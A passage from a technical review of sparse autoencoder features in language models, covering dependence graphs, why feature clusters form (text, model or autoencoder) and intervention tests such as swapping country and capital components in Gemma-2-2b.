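where each β is the coefficient of one other feature and λ sets the price of using it. A small improvement in prediction isn't worth the price, so weak predictors get a coefficient of exactly zero.

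Suppose A is the feature for comments, B the feature for brackets and C a feature for code in general, all scaled to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A and B each have a correlation of 0.6 with C. Their correlation with each other is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, which C fully accounts for. With λ at 0.1, the LASSO predicts A as 0.5 × C and gives B a coefficient of zero. This prediction covers 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 of the correlation between A and B. The remaining 0.06 is less than λ, so adding B would increase the penalty more than it reduced the prediction error.

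The graph therefore links A to C but not to B, although A and B fire together much more than chance predicts. The penalty also partly protects against noise. If the sample correlation between A and B happened to be 0.39, ordinary regression would give B a small coefficient, while the LASSO would still give it zero.

### The dependence graphs and their shuffled control

A preliminary run applied this method to Gemma-2-27b, using a Gemma Scope SAE with about 131,000 features at layer 10 and text from FineWeb, a large collection of web pages. About 134 features fired on an average token. Running the LASSO with every other feature as a possible predictor would take a great deal of computation, so the procedure first tested correlations and kept only the strongest candidates for each feature. It then ran the LASSO on those candidates and kept a link, or edge, between two features only if the LASSO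 had selected each as a predictor of the other.

These steps were repeated on 30 random samples of activations, each with a control in which each feature's values were shuffled independently. Shuffling preserves how often and how strongly each feature fires but destroys every relationship between features, so any edge in the control is false.

| Found in at least | Edges in the real data | Edges expected from the shuffled data |
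|---|---|---|
| 1 sample | 204,609 | 196,273 |
| 2 samples | 57,047 | 1,981 |
| 3 samples | 31,429 | 110 |
| 5 samples | 15,165 | 1 |
| 10 samples | 5,286 | 0 |
| 30 samples | 302 | 0 |

An edge found in only one sample is poor evidence, because the shuffled data produced almost as many such edges. Among edges found in at least two samples, the expected share of false ones falls to about 3.5% (1,981 of 57,047).

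The first row overstates the share of false edges. If about 55,000 of the edges found at least twice are genuine, they are also among the 204,609, so at most about 73% of that total can be false, not 96%. The 96% figure is probably too high because chance matches in the shuffled data fill places on the candidate lists that genuine neighbours take in the real data.

The control was necessary because false edges tend to recur, which a formula that assumed random errors would have missed. The shuffled samples gave about 6,600 edges each, while the SAE has 8.6 billion possible pairs. If false edges fell on pairs at random, only about two pairs would turn up in more than one of the 30 samples. In fact, 1,981 did, which suggests that the method repeatedly makes the same mistakes on certain features.

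The 57,047 edges average 0.87 per feature, which fits Clarke and colleagues' finding that most features have no strong partners. But the run used only 200 activation samples per feature, so it probably also missed many real dependencies.

The 302 edges found in all 30 samples linked features into separate groups. Some groups of five to nine features covered possessive pronouns, forms of "to be", words such as "which" and "who" followed by verbs, and "has been". A larger group of 98 features was harder to interpret, and parts of it mixed technical terms, legal language and code. Many of the smallest groups seemed to consist of duplicate features with very similar decoder vectors.

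Across the stable edges, the strength of an edge was only weakly correlated with the cosine similarity of its two features. Some linked features were close together and others were not. Linked features could still be closer together than chance, because the plot includes only pairs that had passed a demanding selection, and a correlation is often weaker within such a set than in the whole population. For example, all linked pairs could have cosines of 0.2 or more, far above chance, without the strongest edges having the highest cosines. Comparing linked pairs with unlinked pairs of similar firing frequency would directly test whether linked features are closer together.

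Because most SAE activations are zero, they aren't normally distributed, so a missing edge does not guarantee conditional independence. The LASSO can also account only for shared causes that are among the candidates.

*Conditional Dependence Structure in Sparse Autoencoder Features*, a workshop paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), extends the method to more than one Gemma Scope SAE, using FineWeb and WMDP-bio, a collection of biology texts. Some of the structure appears in both collections and some in only one, so these graphs depend on the text, as the functional groups do. The paper concludes that neither cosine similarity nor ordinary correlation explains the graphs well.

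### Why the coarse and fine results can both be true

Large groups can match regions of the space even if the small groups inside them are scattered. Suppose 16,384 features form 1,024 small groups of 16 that fire together, half of them in code and half in English. Each decoder vector has a component that shows whether the feature belongs to code or English, and is otherwise random. A classifier could then separate the two halves perfectly, but it could only pick a feature's small group at random from the 512 in the correct half. It would be right 0.2% of the time, barely better than the 0.1% expected by chance.

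The reverse is also possible, as the example of randomly placed families in the section on baselines showed. A result at one scale doesn't imply the same result at the other, so we can't infer the result for a thousand groups from the result for two.

Some of the apparent disagreement comes from what each study measured.

| Study | Starts from | Unit of text | Measure | Model and layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
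| Li and colleagues | Firing | 256 tokens | Phi and four others | Gemma-2-2b, layer 12 |
| HDBSCAN clusters | Position | None | Cosine similarity | GPT-2 small and Gemma-2-2b, many layers |
| Clarke and colleagues | Firing | One token | Jaccard | GPT-2 small, layers 0 and 8; Gemma-2-2b, four layers |
| Preliminary dependence graph | Firing | One token | Conditional dependence | Gemma-2-27b, layer 10 |

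Measuring the correlation between two features over tokens instead of blocks can be enough to change its sign. In a hypothetical sample of 1,000 blocks of 256 tokens, a "Monday" feature and a "Tuesday" feature each fire on 200 tokens spread across 100 blocks. They share 60 blocks but never fire on the same token. Their phi is 0.56 over blocks and very slightly negative over tokens. Real weekday features are less exclusive, and some fire on several days, but the effect applies to any set of related words that alternate in a text.

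The change from correlation to conditional dependence matters even more. Two features that fire independently within code can have a phi of 0.44, but conditioning on a third feature that fires in all code would remove the link between them. Shared document type is probably a large part of why the code and mathematics features group together, and the LASSO is meant to remove this kind of relationship. The dependence graphs could therefore be accurate about direct links without contradicting Li and colleagues' findings about the large groups.

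The choice of layer may also contribute. Gemma-2-27b has 46 layers, so layer 10 is fairly early, and the stable groups there are mostly grammatical. In Gemma-2-2b, the link between features lying close together and firing together was weaker in the earliest layer than at layer 12.

The neighbour test of Li and colleagues is still evidence that position and firing agree at a fine scale, since close neighbours had higher phi coefficients on average. Because that test starts from position and the dependence graphs start from firing, their results can both hold, as the example of five neighbours and fifty partners shows. The near-duplicates in the dependence graph are also consistent with the neighbour test, because they are close in position and strongly linked in firing. Position and firing seem to agree least for features that are related but are not versions of each other.

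No study has yet varied the scale while holding everything else fixed. Such a study would need to use one SAE, count how often features fire together over single tokens, sentences and 256-token blocks, and form groups of two to several thousand features. For each group size, researchers could compare the average cosine similarity within groups with that of random groups matched for firing frequency, then repeat the comparison after removing near-duplicates.

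## Finding out whether the text, the model or the autoencoder produces the clusters

Li and colleagues write in their conclusion that they have not explained why the structure forms. The text could be the cause, since features for code fire together in any collection that contains programs. The language model could be the cause if its later layers work better when related features are close together. The SAE could also be the cause if training pulls the decoder vectors of features that fire together towards each other, even when the model's directions are perpendicular. Comparisons with shuffled labels and random vectors can't distinguish these causes, because they only test whether position and function are related at all.

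### The text: when overlap helps

In the basic toy models of 2022, overlap between two directions increased the loss, so training tended to reduce the overlap. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) shows that overlap can be useful when features are correlated. The paper's network compresses many features into a short vector, as a language model does under the superposition hypothesis. An SAE does the reverse, expanding a vector into many features.

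The input is a list of zeros and ones that records which of 10,000 words occur in a passage. The network multiplies the list by a matrix W to get m numbers, where m is much smaller than 10,000, and then uses the same matrix to reconstruct the list. Each word i has one direction, wᵢ, for both steps. Its reconstruction is

f̂ᵢ = ReLU(‖wᵢ‖² fᵢ + Σ (wᵢ · wⱼ) fⱼ + bᵢ)

where fⱼ is 1 if word j is present and 0 if it is absent, the sum runs over all the other words, and bᵢ is an offset. The first term is the word's own signal and the sum is the interference from other words.

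Suppose "Beatles" and "Lennon" always occur together and the network has one dimension for both. It can give each word a weight of 1/√2, or about 0.71. When both words are present, the reconstruction of "Beatles" gets 0.5 from "Beatles" itself and 0.5 from "Lennon", which adds up to the correct value of 1. Without the interference from "Lennon", it would be only 0.5.

The same happens with more words if m dimensions can hold all the variation in the data. Leaving out the ReLU and measuring each word relative to its average, the best network then reconstructs every word perfectly, so f̂ᵢ = fᵢ. Rearranging the formula gives

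interference on word i = (1 − ‖wᵢ‖²) fᵢ

The network projects the data onto the m directions along which the data varies most. The overlap between two words then reflects how strongly they are correlated within those directions, so words that occur together end up pointing in similar directions. Each word's own direction is too short to supply the full signal, and the interference, which is proportional to the signal, makes up the difference.

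Weight decay, a common training penalty on the sum of the squared weights, favours this solution. In the example, the two squared lengths add up to 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, whereas two perpendicular directions of length one would add up to 2 and need a second dimension. In general, a network that relies on the ReLU to remove interference needs directions of about length one, so its squared weights add up to roughly d, the number of words it represents. For the projection, the sum is the trace of WᵀW, which is m because the matrix has m eigenvalues equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0. With 10,000 words and 200 dimensions, the sum is 200 for the projection and up to 10,000 for the network that relies on the ReLU.

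Real text fits only approximately into m dimensions, and the leftover variation produces some false signals. The ReLU and a negative offset remove many of them, so a trained network can use helpful overlap while filtering out harmful overlap.

### Clusters without a language model

Prieto and colleagues tested this on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They joined 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs into each passage, which gave about 1.6 million passages for training, and left out very common words such as prepositions. With 200 dimensions, a UMAP map of the word directions had distinct clusters for verbs, names, sports and other categories. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions and became stronger again when the researchers added weight decay, as the argument predicts. A language model sorted the 4,000 most common words into categories and the researchers corrected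 the results by hand, so the map did not influence the categories. But the evidence for clusters is visual, and the researchers reported no score for how well the categories match the positions.

A linear decoder, with no ReLU to filter interference, recovered which months were present with an R² of 0.98, meaning that it accounted for 98% of the variation. No two month directions were perpendicular, but their overlap did not prevent this recovery. The directions also formed a circle in calendar order. January occurs with February and December more often than with August, and the circle already appears in the main axes of the raw word data, before any network has processed it.

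This matters for the circles of days and months that Engels and colleagues found in GPT-2 and Mistral-7B. A circle in calendar order looks like something a model would learn for reasoning about dates, but it could also come from compressing words that occur together in a seasonal pattern.

The reconstruction of some words depended almost entirely on context. The network hardly reconstructed "Beatles" when it was the only word in the input. In real passages, the R² for "Beatles" was above 0.5, and the other words improved its reconstruction in 81% of the passages that contained it. Even words with an R² below 0.3 formed sensible clusters. A word can therefore be in the right neighbourhood when the network has kept little information about it, so a well-placed decoder vector doesn't prove that the model represents the concept accurately.

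These experiments produce clusters and circles without a language model or an SAE, so correlations in text, together with compression, are enough to produce such shapes. The same process could have produced the code and mathematics group in Gemma-2-2b, but these experiments don't show that it did.

One difference is that the network compresses a whole passage into one vector, while an activation vector in a language model belongs to one token. Any two words in the passage can therefore help reconstruct each other, but two features can do so only if both are active at the same token. Li and colleagues count features as firing together even if they fire 200 tokens apart. The mechanism could apply to features that stay active through a whole program, but it explains less about a feature for function names and another for closing brackets if the two never fire on the same token.

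Prieto and colleagues partly closed this gap by training a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to list at every position all the words that had occurred so far. Clusters and a circle of months appeared in this model too. However, the task forces the network to keep the whole passage in memory, and ordinary next-word prediction does not.

The network also uses the same weights for compressing and reconstructing, whereas an SAE has separate encoder weights. In an SAE, the overlap between two decoder vectors therefore doesn't determine how much one feature's presence changes the other's strength. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes an extreme case in which a decoder vector points in the correct direction but its feature almost never fires, because other features are nearly always selected instead.

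The most direct control for the text would keep each word's frequency but break its links with other words. In the small network, this means shuffling each word's record among the passages, independently of the other words, and training again. If the clusters come from co-occurrence, they should disappear. For a language model, the equivalent is to train two copies on texts with different correlations, which is practical only for small models. An easier test is to compare models of different sizes. If compression causes the overlap, more dimensions should weaken it, as they did for the words. But larger models probably also represent more features, so a lack of change would be weak evidence against compression.

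### The model: positions that later layers use

Jake Mendel argues in an essay written at Apollo Research that superposition alone doesn't explain feature positions. He imagines a researcher trying to build a working copy of a model's activation space from a description of every feature and a record of when it fires. If nothing else mattered, the researcher could assign the features to any set of nearly perpendicular directions. Mendel thinks this copy would be much less useful to a model, because the weekdays would no longer be in order around a circle and other groups of neighbouring features would be scattered. Giving the researcher the decoder matrix would restore the positions, but it wouldn't explain why the features have them.

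The argument gives a convincing reason to study the positions of features, but it doesn't settle what produces them. The inner products between all pairs of features determine their arrangement apart from a rotation, and Prieto and colleagues show how such inner products can come from correlations in text. Mendel also suggests that clusters may be a by-product. In any space that places similar sentences near each other, a sentence about a blue boat will be close to sentences about boats and sentences about blue things. Those clusters would reflect the subjects people write about, and the model's computation might depend on some other property of the space.

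Structure can also appear when the inputs have no correlations. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after dividing by 113. Each pair of numbers occurs only once in the data, so no number appears more often with some numbers than with others. The vectors for the numbers still form circles, because the network computes with sines and cosines, and angles wrap around as remainders do.

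In a second task, a network learned to classify which of eight compass directions leads from one American city to another, using the 1,000 most populous cities. Again, no pair occurs more than once. A linear probe trained on some of the city vectors predicted the coordinates of other cities with an R² of 0.98, so the vectors encode where the cities are. When the researchers kept only the two directions in the vectors that encode the coordinates, accuracy fell only from 97.9% to 93.2%. Removing just those two directions reduced it to 22.4%.

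Prieto and colleagues call a quantity like longitude a value-coding feature, in contrast to a presence-coding feature such as "this word is here". To tell the two apart, they test whether the geometry follows the pattern of co-occurrence. The test works well for the cities, which have no such pattern, but less well for months, because either calendar arithmetic or seasonal co-occurrence would produce the same circle.

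A model can use such a shape, whatever the shape's origin. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) moved the activations of Llama-3.1-8B step by step from the average position for Wednesday to the average for Thursday, and the model's output probabilities changed smoothly.

Both the text and the model could contribute to the code and mathematics group. Whether a passage is code strongly affects which word comes next, so it would be useful for a model to represent this with one direction. If the decoder vectors of many code features each contained a small amount of that direction, a classifier could separate them from the rest. The features would then fire together because of the text, but their vectors would share a component because the model tracks the type of document.

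### Autoencoders trained on untrained models

One way to test the model's contribution is to randomise its weights, train an SAE on the randomised model and repeat the measurement. Any structure that remains can't come from what the model learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on randomised Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, but they measured how interpretable the features are instead of where they lie.

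For each feature, a language model wrote an explanation from examples of text, then used it to judge whether the right words were highlighted in other examples. In many settings, the scores for randomised models were close to those for trained ones, especially for the larger models. In another control, a word got a new random input vector each time it appeared, and the scores fell almost to chance, so the method does not give high scores to everything.

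Features in trained models respond to a wider range of words in later layers, whereas those in the randomised models mostly responded to one word or a few at every layer. A clear label is therefore weak evidence that a feature reflects something the model learned. The same caution applies to the neighbourhoods read by hand at the start of this report.

The result of Li and colleagues' test on such a model is hard to predict. Features for single words such as "def" and "return" would still fire in the same documents, so grouping by co-occurrence should still produce a code group. If the words had unrelated random vectors, the features' positions would probably have little to do with this grouping. But even random attention mixes some of the earlier words into each activation vector, so tokens in a program might share a "code" component that nobody trained the model to produce. One version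 of the control also keeps the trained word vectors, which already place related words close together, so a proper test would need both versions.

Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, did measure the decoder vectors, using a score for how evenly they share the available dimensions. Each feature has a leverage, h, which is low when many other features point along the same directions. The leverages of all features add up to the number of dimensions. For F features in d dimensions, the score is

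R = d / (F(F − d)) × (Σ 1/hᵢ − F)

R equals 1 when all the leverages are equal and is higher otherwise. Three vectors in a plane at 120 degrees to each other have a leverage of 2/3 each, so R is 1. If two of them point in the same direction and the third is perpendicular, the leverages are 1/2, 1/2 and 1, and R is 1.33.

All the published decoder matrices scored higher, at 1.0055 to 1.2018, than random matrices of the same shape, which scored 1.0000 to 1.0005. Borobia and colleagues then used the same recipe to train SAEs on a trained model and on a randomly initialised copy of it. In all ten pairs of layers, the SAE for the random copy scored close to 1, between 1.0038 and 1.0065. They conclude that the extra unevenness comes from what the model learned and not from fitting an SAE.

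This is the published control closest to the one needed for the functional groups, and its result makes it less likely that SAE training alone shapes the feature cloud. But it can't settle the question about clusters, because R doesn't detect clusters that are evenly spread. For example, replacing each of the three vectors at 120 degrees with two identical copies changes every leverage to 1/3 but leaves R at 1. An untrained model also gives the SAE different features to learn, so a process such as leakage between a broad code feature and narrower ones might have no suitable features to act on.

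### The autoencoder: splitting and absorption

An SAE can learn neighbouring features from directions that are perpendicular in the model. Suppose the model has three mutually perpendicular directions of length one: g for "this is code", s₁ for function names and s₂ for closing brackets. On a function name, the activation vector is g + s₁. An SAE with a separate feature for each direction needs two features of strength 1, so the sparsity penalty, λ times the sum of the strengths, is 2λ. A single length-one feature in the direction g + s₁ gives the same reconstruction with a strength of √2, which lowers the penalty to about 1.41λ. The same reduction applies to a feature in the direction g + s₂ on closing brackets, and these two features have a cosine similarity of 0.5 because both contain g.

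If the SAE has enough features to do the same for brackets, it ends up with the decoder vectors (g + s₁)/√2 and (g + s₂)/√2. Their cosine is 0.5, because each contains an equal share of g. If the SAE did this for a hundred kinds of code token, it would have a hundred features with pairwise cosines of 0.5. This is one way feature splitting can produce a tight family.

A related problem, feature absorption, occurs when a general feature stops firing in cases that a specific feature covers. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, give the example of a feature for American cities that doesn't fire on "New York" or "Detroit" because those cities have their own features. The specific feature's decoder vector then also has to include the general direction. Absorption occurs only when features form a hierarchy, such as cities and particular cities, and it gets worse as the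 SAE gets wider.

Code is a plausible general feature in such a hierarchy. A single "code" direction in the model could become a component of thousands of decoder vectors, and the SAE would then show a region for code where the model has only one direction. The shared component could be small. In the earlier example, a classifier could separate two groups of features almost perfectly when their components along one direction were +0.04 and −0.04.

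### Hedging and leakage

Chanin and colleagues mainly study what happens when an SAE has too few features. If two features in the model are correlated and only one has its own entry in the SAE, that entry can reduce the reconstruction error by including part of the other feature. They call this hedging. Unlike absorption, hedging comes from the reconstruction error, needs only correlation and gets worse as the SAE gets narrower.

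They demonstrated hedging with two perpendicular features and an SAE with a single entry. When the features were independent, the entry's decoder vector matched the first feature. When the second feature could fire only with the first, and did so 20% of the time, the decoder vector contained about a quarter as much of the second as of the first. When the features were merely more likely to fire together, a strong enough sparsity penalty removed the hedging. When they tended not to fire together, the decoder vector contained a negative amount of the second feature.

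To look for hedging in real SAEs, they added 64 new features to a trained SAE, continued training, and checked whether the old decoder vectors moved along the directions of the new ones more than along random directions. For comparison, they gave a copy without new features the same extra training. At layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b, the layer where Li and colleagues found their groups, hedging was much stronger in SAEs with 4,096 or fewer features than in those with 65,536, but it never reached zero. In one case, they added a single feature, which responded to links to style sheets in web pages. The old decoder vector that lost the most of this new direction belonged to a feature for "rel", the HTML attribute that such links use.

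Strictly, hedging occurs only when a feature has no entry of its own. When the toy SAE had an entry for each of the two features, it learned both correctly despite their correlation. Features that have their own entries can still leak into each other if the SAE is allowed to use too few features at once. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) describes this in toy SAEs trained on data with an average of 11 active features. An SAE allowed to use 11 at once learned the true directions. When the limit was 5, the SAE mixed parts of correlated features into each other, which affected every decoder vector.

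A small amount of such leakage has a large effect on cosines. Let a and b be perpendicular directions of length one, and suppose that each decoder vector picks up 10% of the other feature:

a′ = a + 0.1b and b′ = b + 0.1a

If a and b are orthogonal unit vectors, the inner product of a + 0.1b and b + 0.1a is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. Each sum has a squared length of 1 + 0.01 = 1.01, so their cosine is 0.2 / 1.01, or about 0.198. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2b, this is more than nine standard deviations above the average for random directions. If only one of the two vectors has 10% of the other added to it, the cosine is about 0.1.

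Hedging has a smaller effect if both decoder vectors pick up 10% of a third feature that has no dictionary entry, because their cosine is then only about 0.01. That is too small to make them near neighbours, but the same component in thousands of code features could still help a classifier.

Leakage of this kind would produce the result that Li and colleagues found in their neighbour test. The more often two features fire together, the more they would mix, and the closer their decoder vectors would become. The test therefore can't show how much of the closeness was already present in the model.

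Comparing SAEs of different widths helps separate the explanations, because hedging predicts that related features move apart as an SAE gets wider, while absorption predicts that they move closer together. For the spelling features described earlier, the median cosine was much lower in an SAE four times as wide, which fits hedging. But that SAE could also use twice as many features at once, so the lower cosine fits the mechanism in *Sparse but Wrong* equally well.

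A stronger control would use synthetic activations with known directions. We could keep the real SAE's record of which features fire at each token, give every feature a new random direction, and add up the active features at each token to make activation vectors. The features would still fire together as they did in the real SAE, but their positions would be unrelated to their subjects. A new SAE trained on these vectors should show a match between functional groups and positions only if SAE training creates one.

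### Different seeds find different features

SAE training starts from random numbers, which a seed determines. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their seeds. They paired the features of two SAEs to maximize the average cosine, once using encoder vectors and once using decoder vectors. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in each case. The SAEs shared 42% of about 32,800 features for a part of Pythia-160M, but only 30% of about 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B.

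The features without a match were often interpretable. Even across nine seeds, about 35% of features appeared in only one SAE. Overlap was higher in smaller SAEs and in those that used the older type of sparsity penalty.

These results undermine claims about individual features more than claims about regions. Two SAEs could divide the code region into different features and still place that region in the same part of the space. All SAEs trained on one layer share the same activation space, so we can test this by training the code-versus-English classifier on the decoder vectors of one SAE and applying it to those of another with a different seed. If the classifier works about as well on both, the region isn't specific to one training run. It could still be an artefact of SAE training in general, since absorption and leakage would recur with every seed.

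The existing Gemma Scope SAEs can't provide this comparison. Paulo and Belrose report, citing personal communication with the Google DeepMind team, that all of them started from the same seed. Starting vectors contain no information about subjects, so the shared seed probably doesn't explain a code region. But similar results from several Gemma Scope SAEs are not independent repeats.

### Features that share a curved surface

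Geometry may explain some of the disagreement between seeds. Bhalla and colleagues studied concepts whose values vary continuously, such as temperature, colour and years. In Llama-3.1-8B, the activations for such a concept lie along a curved line or surface (a manifold). The SAEs they trained used many overlapping features to cover it, each responding to only part of the surface, although a few features firing together at every point could in principle span the flat space that contains it. Among the features for years, some responded to the decade and others to years ending in a particular digit.

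Many different sets of features can tile a surface equally well. Suppose one SAE has three features that cover a circle at angles of 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and an SAE trained with another seed has features at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. The nearest features in the two SAEs have a cosine of 0.5, so no features match at the 0.7 threshold, although both sets cover the same circle. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this accounts for some of the instability, but they don't measure how much.

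Tiling also makes cosine similarity a weaker sign that features share a subject. If eight features are spaced evenly around a circle, they all belong to one concept, yet neighbours have a cosine of 0.71, features two steps apart have a cosine of 0, and opposite ones have a cosine of −1. Bhalla and colleagues took the three most important features for each of colours, weekdays and temperature, and tried to recover the three groups with five measures of similarity. Decoder cosine failed to recover them, while the clearest groups came from the probability that one feature fires given that another does, and from a model of direct links between features that resembles the dependence graphs in the previous section. That model also counts a strong tendency not to fire together as a link, because neighbouring tiles may rarely fire together.

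The comparison covers only nine features, and all three concepts are continuous. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* still groups features by their decoder vectors, on the grounds that these vectors show which features write to the same part of the residual stream. Its method uses shared subspaces instead of high cosines, so tiling is less of a problem. Code and mathematics don't obviously form a continuous scale, but if parts of the group are tilings, its features could be related without being close together.

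### Controls on the mathematics and code group

The published controls for the mathematics and code group are the shuffled cluster labels and the random vectors. Neither changes the text, the model or the SAE training. No published study appears to have applied a control for any of these three possible causes to this group, although one may exist.

| Control | Cause it tests | Closest existing work | Applied to the mathematics and code group? |
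|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain on text with altered correlations | Text | Prieto and colleagues produce clusters from word data alone | None found |
| Train an SAE on a randomised model | Model | Heap and colleagues measure interpretability; Borobia and colleagues measure evenness | None found |
| Train SAEs with several seeds | A single SAE run | Paulo and Belrose count shared features | None found |
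| Train SAEs of several widths | Hedging and absorption | Chanin and colleagues measure hedging at the same layer | None found |
| Train an SAE on synthetic activations | SAE training in general | Toy models with a few known features | None found |

The existing evidence suggests that the text, the model and the autoencoder all contribute. Document types in The Pile would make code features fire together regardless of the model. The untrained-model result suggests that much of the cloud's uneven shape comes from the trained model. The toy SAEs show that SAE training can move features that fire together closer to each other, but nobody has measured how large this effect is at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b. Retraining the SAE on the synthetic activations would measure it directly, without retraining the language model.

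## Testing by intervention whether a group of features acts as a unit

The model may not use the clusters, whatever produces them. Thousands of features could fire on code and point in similar directions, yet contribute little to the model's predictions about code or each have a separate function. To test this, researchers have to change the features while the model runs and measure how its output changes.

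### Why records of firing are not enough

Suppose features A and B always fire on the same tokens and with the same strength. The model's score for some next word could be 2a, 2b or a + b, where a and b are the two strengths. If both strengths are 3, all three formulas give 6, and we can't tell which is right by running the model on more ordinary text. We can tell by setting A to zero and leaving B at 3, because the score is then 0 if the formula is 2a, 6 if it is 2b and 3 if it is a + b.

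*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) proves a general version of this. If an intervention moves the activations in a direction along which they never vary across the observed texts, records of activations and outputs cannot determine the size or the sign of its effect. The paper also compares predictions with real ablations in four pairings of a model and an SAE. Among single-feature ablations that had any effect, a linear fit to the records predicted the direction of the change correctly in only 17–35% of cases, probably partly because the fit used only the last token and so predicts no change for a feature that fires earlier. Predictions from the model's gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in the activations, were correct in 91–97% of cases.

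In one example, picked after the main analysis, Gemma-2-9B gives "Turkish" a 34.9% probability of following "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the feature ranked highest in the records barely changed that probability, while ablating the one ranked 23rd raised it to 40.3%.

The decoder vector alone is also not enough to predict a feature's full effect on the output. It directly raises the scores of tokens whose output vectors align with it, as *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) describes. But a contribution at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b also passes through 13 more layers, which can amplify some directions and not respond to others.

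### Ablation and amplification

To ablate a group of features, we subtract their contributions from the activation vector,

x′ = x − Σ fᵢdᵢ

where the sum runs over the group, and let the later layers run on the result. In the two-dimensional miniature, the vector (2.6, 0.8) had a feature with direction (0.6, 0.8) and strength 1.0. Ablating it leaves (2.0, 0). The first entry falls as well, because this feature's direction overlaps with that of its neighbour, (1, 0). Ablating one member of a tight cluster therefore also removes part of what the other members write.

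Some researchers instead replace the whole vector with the SAE's reconstruction, minus the ablated features. In the miniature example, this gives (1.9, 0), because the reconstruction was already off by 0.1. The comparison run has to use the full reconstruction too, or the SAE's error will be counted as an effect of the ablation.

Amplification instead raises the strengths of the features in the group. It tests whether the group can cause a behaviour that the context wouldn't normally produce, whereas ablation tests whether the model depends on the group in a given context. Both tests can give misleading results. Ablation may have no effect if other features carry the same information, and strong amplification can push the activations so far outside their normal range that the model produces gibberish.

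A large loss after ablating a group of features together can have different causes, so testing whether the group works as a unit also requires ablating each feature separately. If one feature out of fifty causes the entire loss, ablating it alone does as much damage as ablating all fifty. If the features can compensate for one another, ablating any one of them does almost nothing, but ablating them all does a lot of damage.

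### Components for countries and capitals

In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran such interventions on groups of features that fire together. They used Gemma-2-2b with an SAE of 16,384 features at each layer. A typical prompt gives the capitals of Peru, South Korea and Saudi Arabia and then asks for China's.

At each layer, they kept the five strongest features on every token. They linked two features in neighbouring layers if their strengths correlated above 0.9 across the tokens of the prompt, and dropped features that fire on more than 1% of tokens in a large corpus. Each connected set of the remaining features is a component. Two features that fire only on the word "China" have a correlation of 1 whatever their strengths, so the method readily joins features that respond to the same word. The method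 does not use decoder vectors, so the members of a component need not lie close together.

In most prompts, ablating two or three components changed the output far more than ablating any other. Deng and colleagues chose among these partly by hand. For countries and their facts, they took the components whose ablation changed the answer in the most sensible way, and for the other tasks they merged several components. The features' published labels were little help. No component for Spain had a label that mentioned Spain, and some components for the word "beautiful" included features about Scotland.

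The ablations showed that the country and the request for its capital could be removed separately. Before any intervention, the model gave "Beijing" a probability of 97%. Without the China component, it favoured other capitals, with Madrid at 39%, Warsaw at 10% and Rome at 9.5%. Without the component for capital cities, its top predictions were "the", "China" and "Beijing", none above 12%.

The team then ablated one component and amplified another, using questions in a different format from the prompts that the components came from. When they ablated the China component and amplified the Nigeria component, the model gave English as the main language of China. When the question was about China's currency, swapping both the country and the relation components could make the model answer with Abuja, Nigeria's capital. The table shows the share of trials in which the model gave the intended wrong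 answer.

| Task | Concept swapped | Relation swapped | Both swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 facts about 10 countries | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| 11 words into 3 languages | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| 5 transformations of 8 verbs | 48% | 23% | 19% |

For countries, these figures come from 270, 60 and 540 trials. In 12 of the 270, too few to matter, the intended answer was also the correct one, because France, Germany and Spain share the euro and English is the listed language of Nigeria, the UK and the USA. Swapping the relation never worked for synonyms, antonyms or past tenses. A larger model, Gemma-2-9B, scored 93%, 97% and 92% on the country task.

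The success rates are somewhat inflated because Deng and colleagues chose the amplification strengths that gave the most successes on the same trials used to calculate the rates. For country swaps, the rate fell from 96% when the added strength was 0.10 of each feature's maximum to 54% at 0.20 and 22% at 0.25.

Intervening on only the single most influential feature for each concept and relation gave 83%, 83% and 75% on the country task, compared with 96%, 93% and 90% for whole components. The groups do better, but one feature produces most of the effect. The paper doesn't report tuning the strength separately for single features, and amplifying a group by the same fraction makes a larger total change. The gap may therefore reflect the size of the change as much as any effect of the features working together.

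Concept and relation components were also in different layers. Eight of the ten country components began in the first layer, as did all the word and verb components. Relation components were mostly in the last quarter to half of the model. The early start of the country components is consistent with how common single-word features are in early layers, since a country's name is a word in the prompt.

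For most components, ablation did limited damage to accuracy on other tasks. With country components ablated, accuracy stayed at 100% on questions about other country facts and on verbs, and fell to 93% on translation. Verb components were much less specific, since ablating them cut accuracy on country facts to 73%.

Deng and colleagues don't report a comparison with random groups of features matched for size, firing frequency and strength. The many components that had little effect partly make up for this, and random features would be unlikely to change the model's answer from Beijing to Abuja. There is good evidence that small groups of features that fire together can control particular answers. This evidence doesn't extend to groups of thousands of features, and it doesn't show whether closeness contributes.

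### What one feature changes in the output

Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, studied the geometry of features' effects on the model's output instead of their positions. They used three types of SAE at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b, each with 65,536 features. For each context in which a feature fires, they ran the model once with the SAE's full reconstruction and once with that feature set to zero. The feature's effect in that context is the difference between the two runs in the model's scores for all possible next tokens, a vector with one entry per token.

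One test compares the directions of a feature's effect vectors across up to 64 contexts by averaging the cosine between every pair. An average of at least 0.8 means that ablating the feature does nearly the same thing in all of these contexts.

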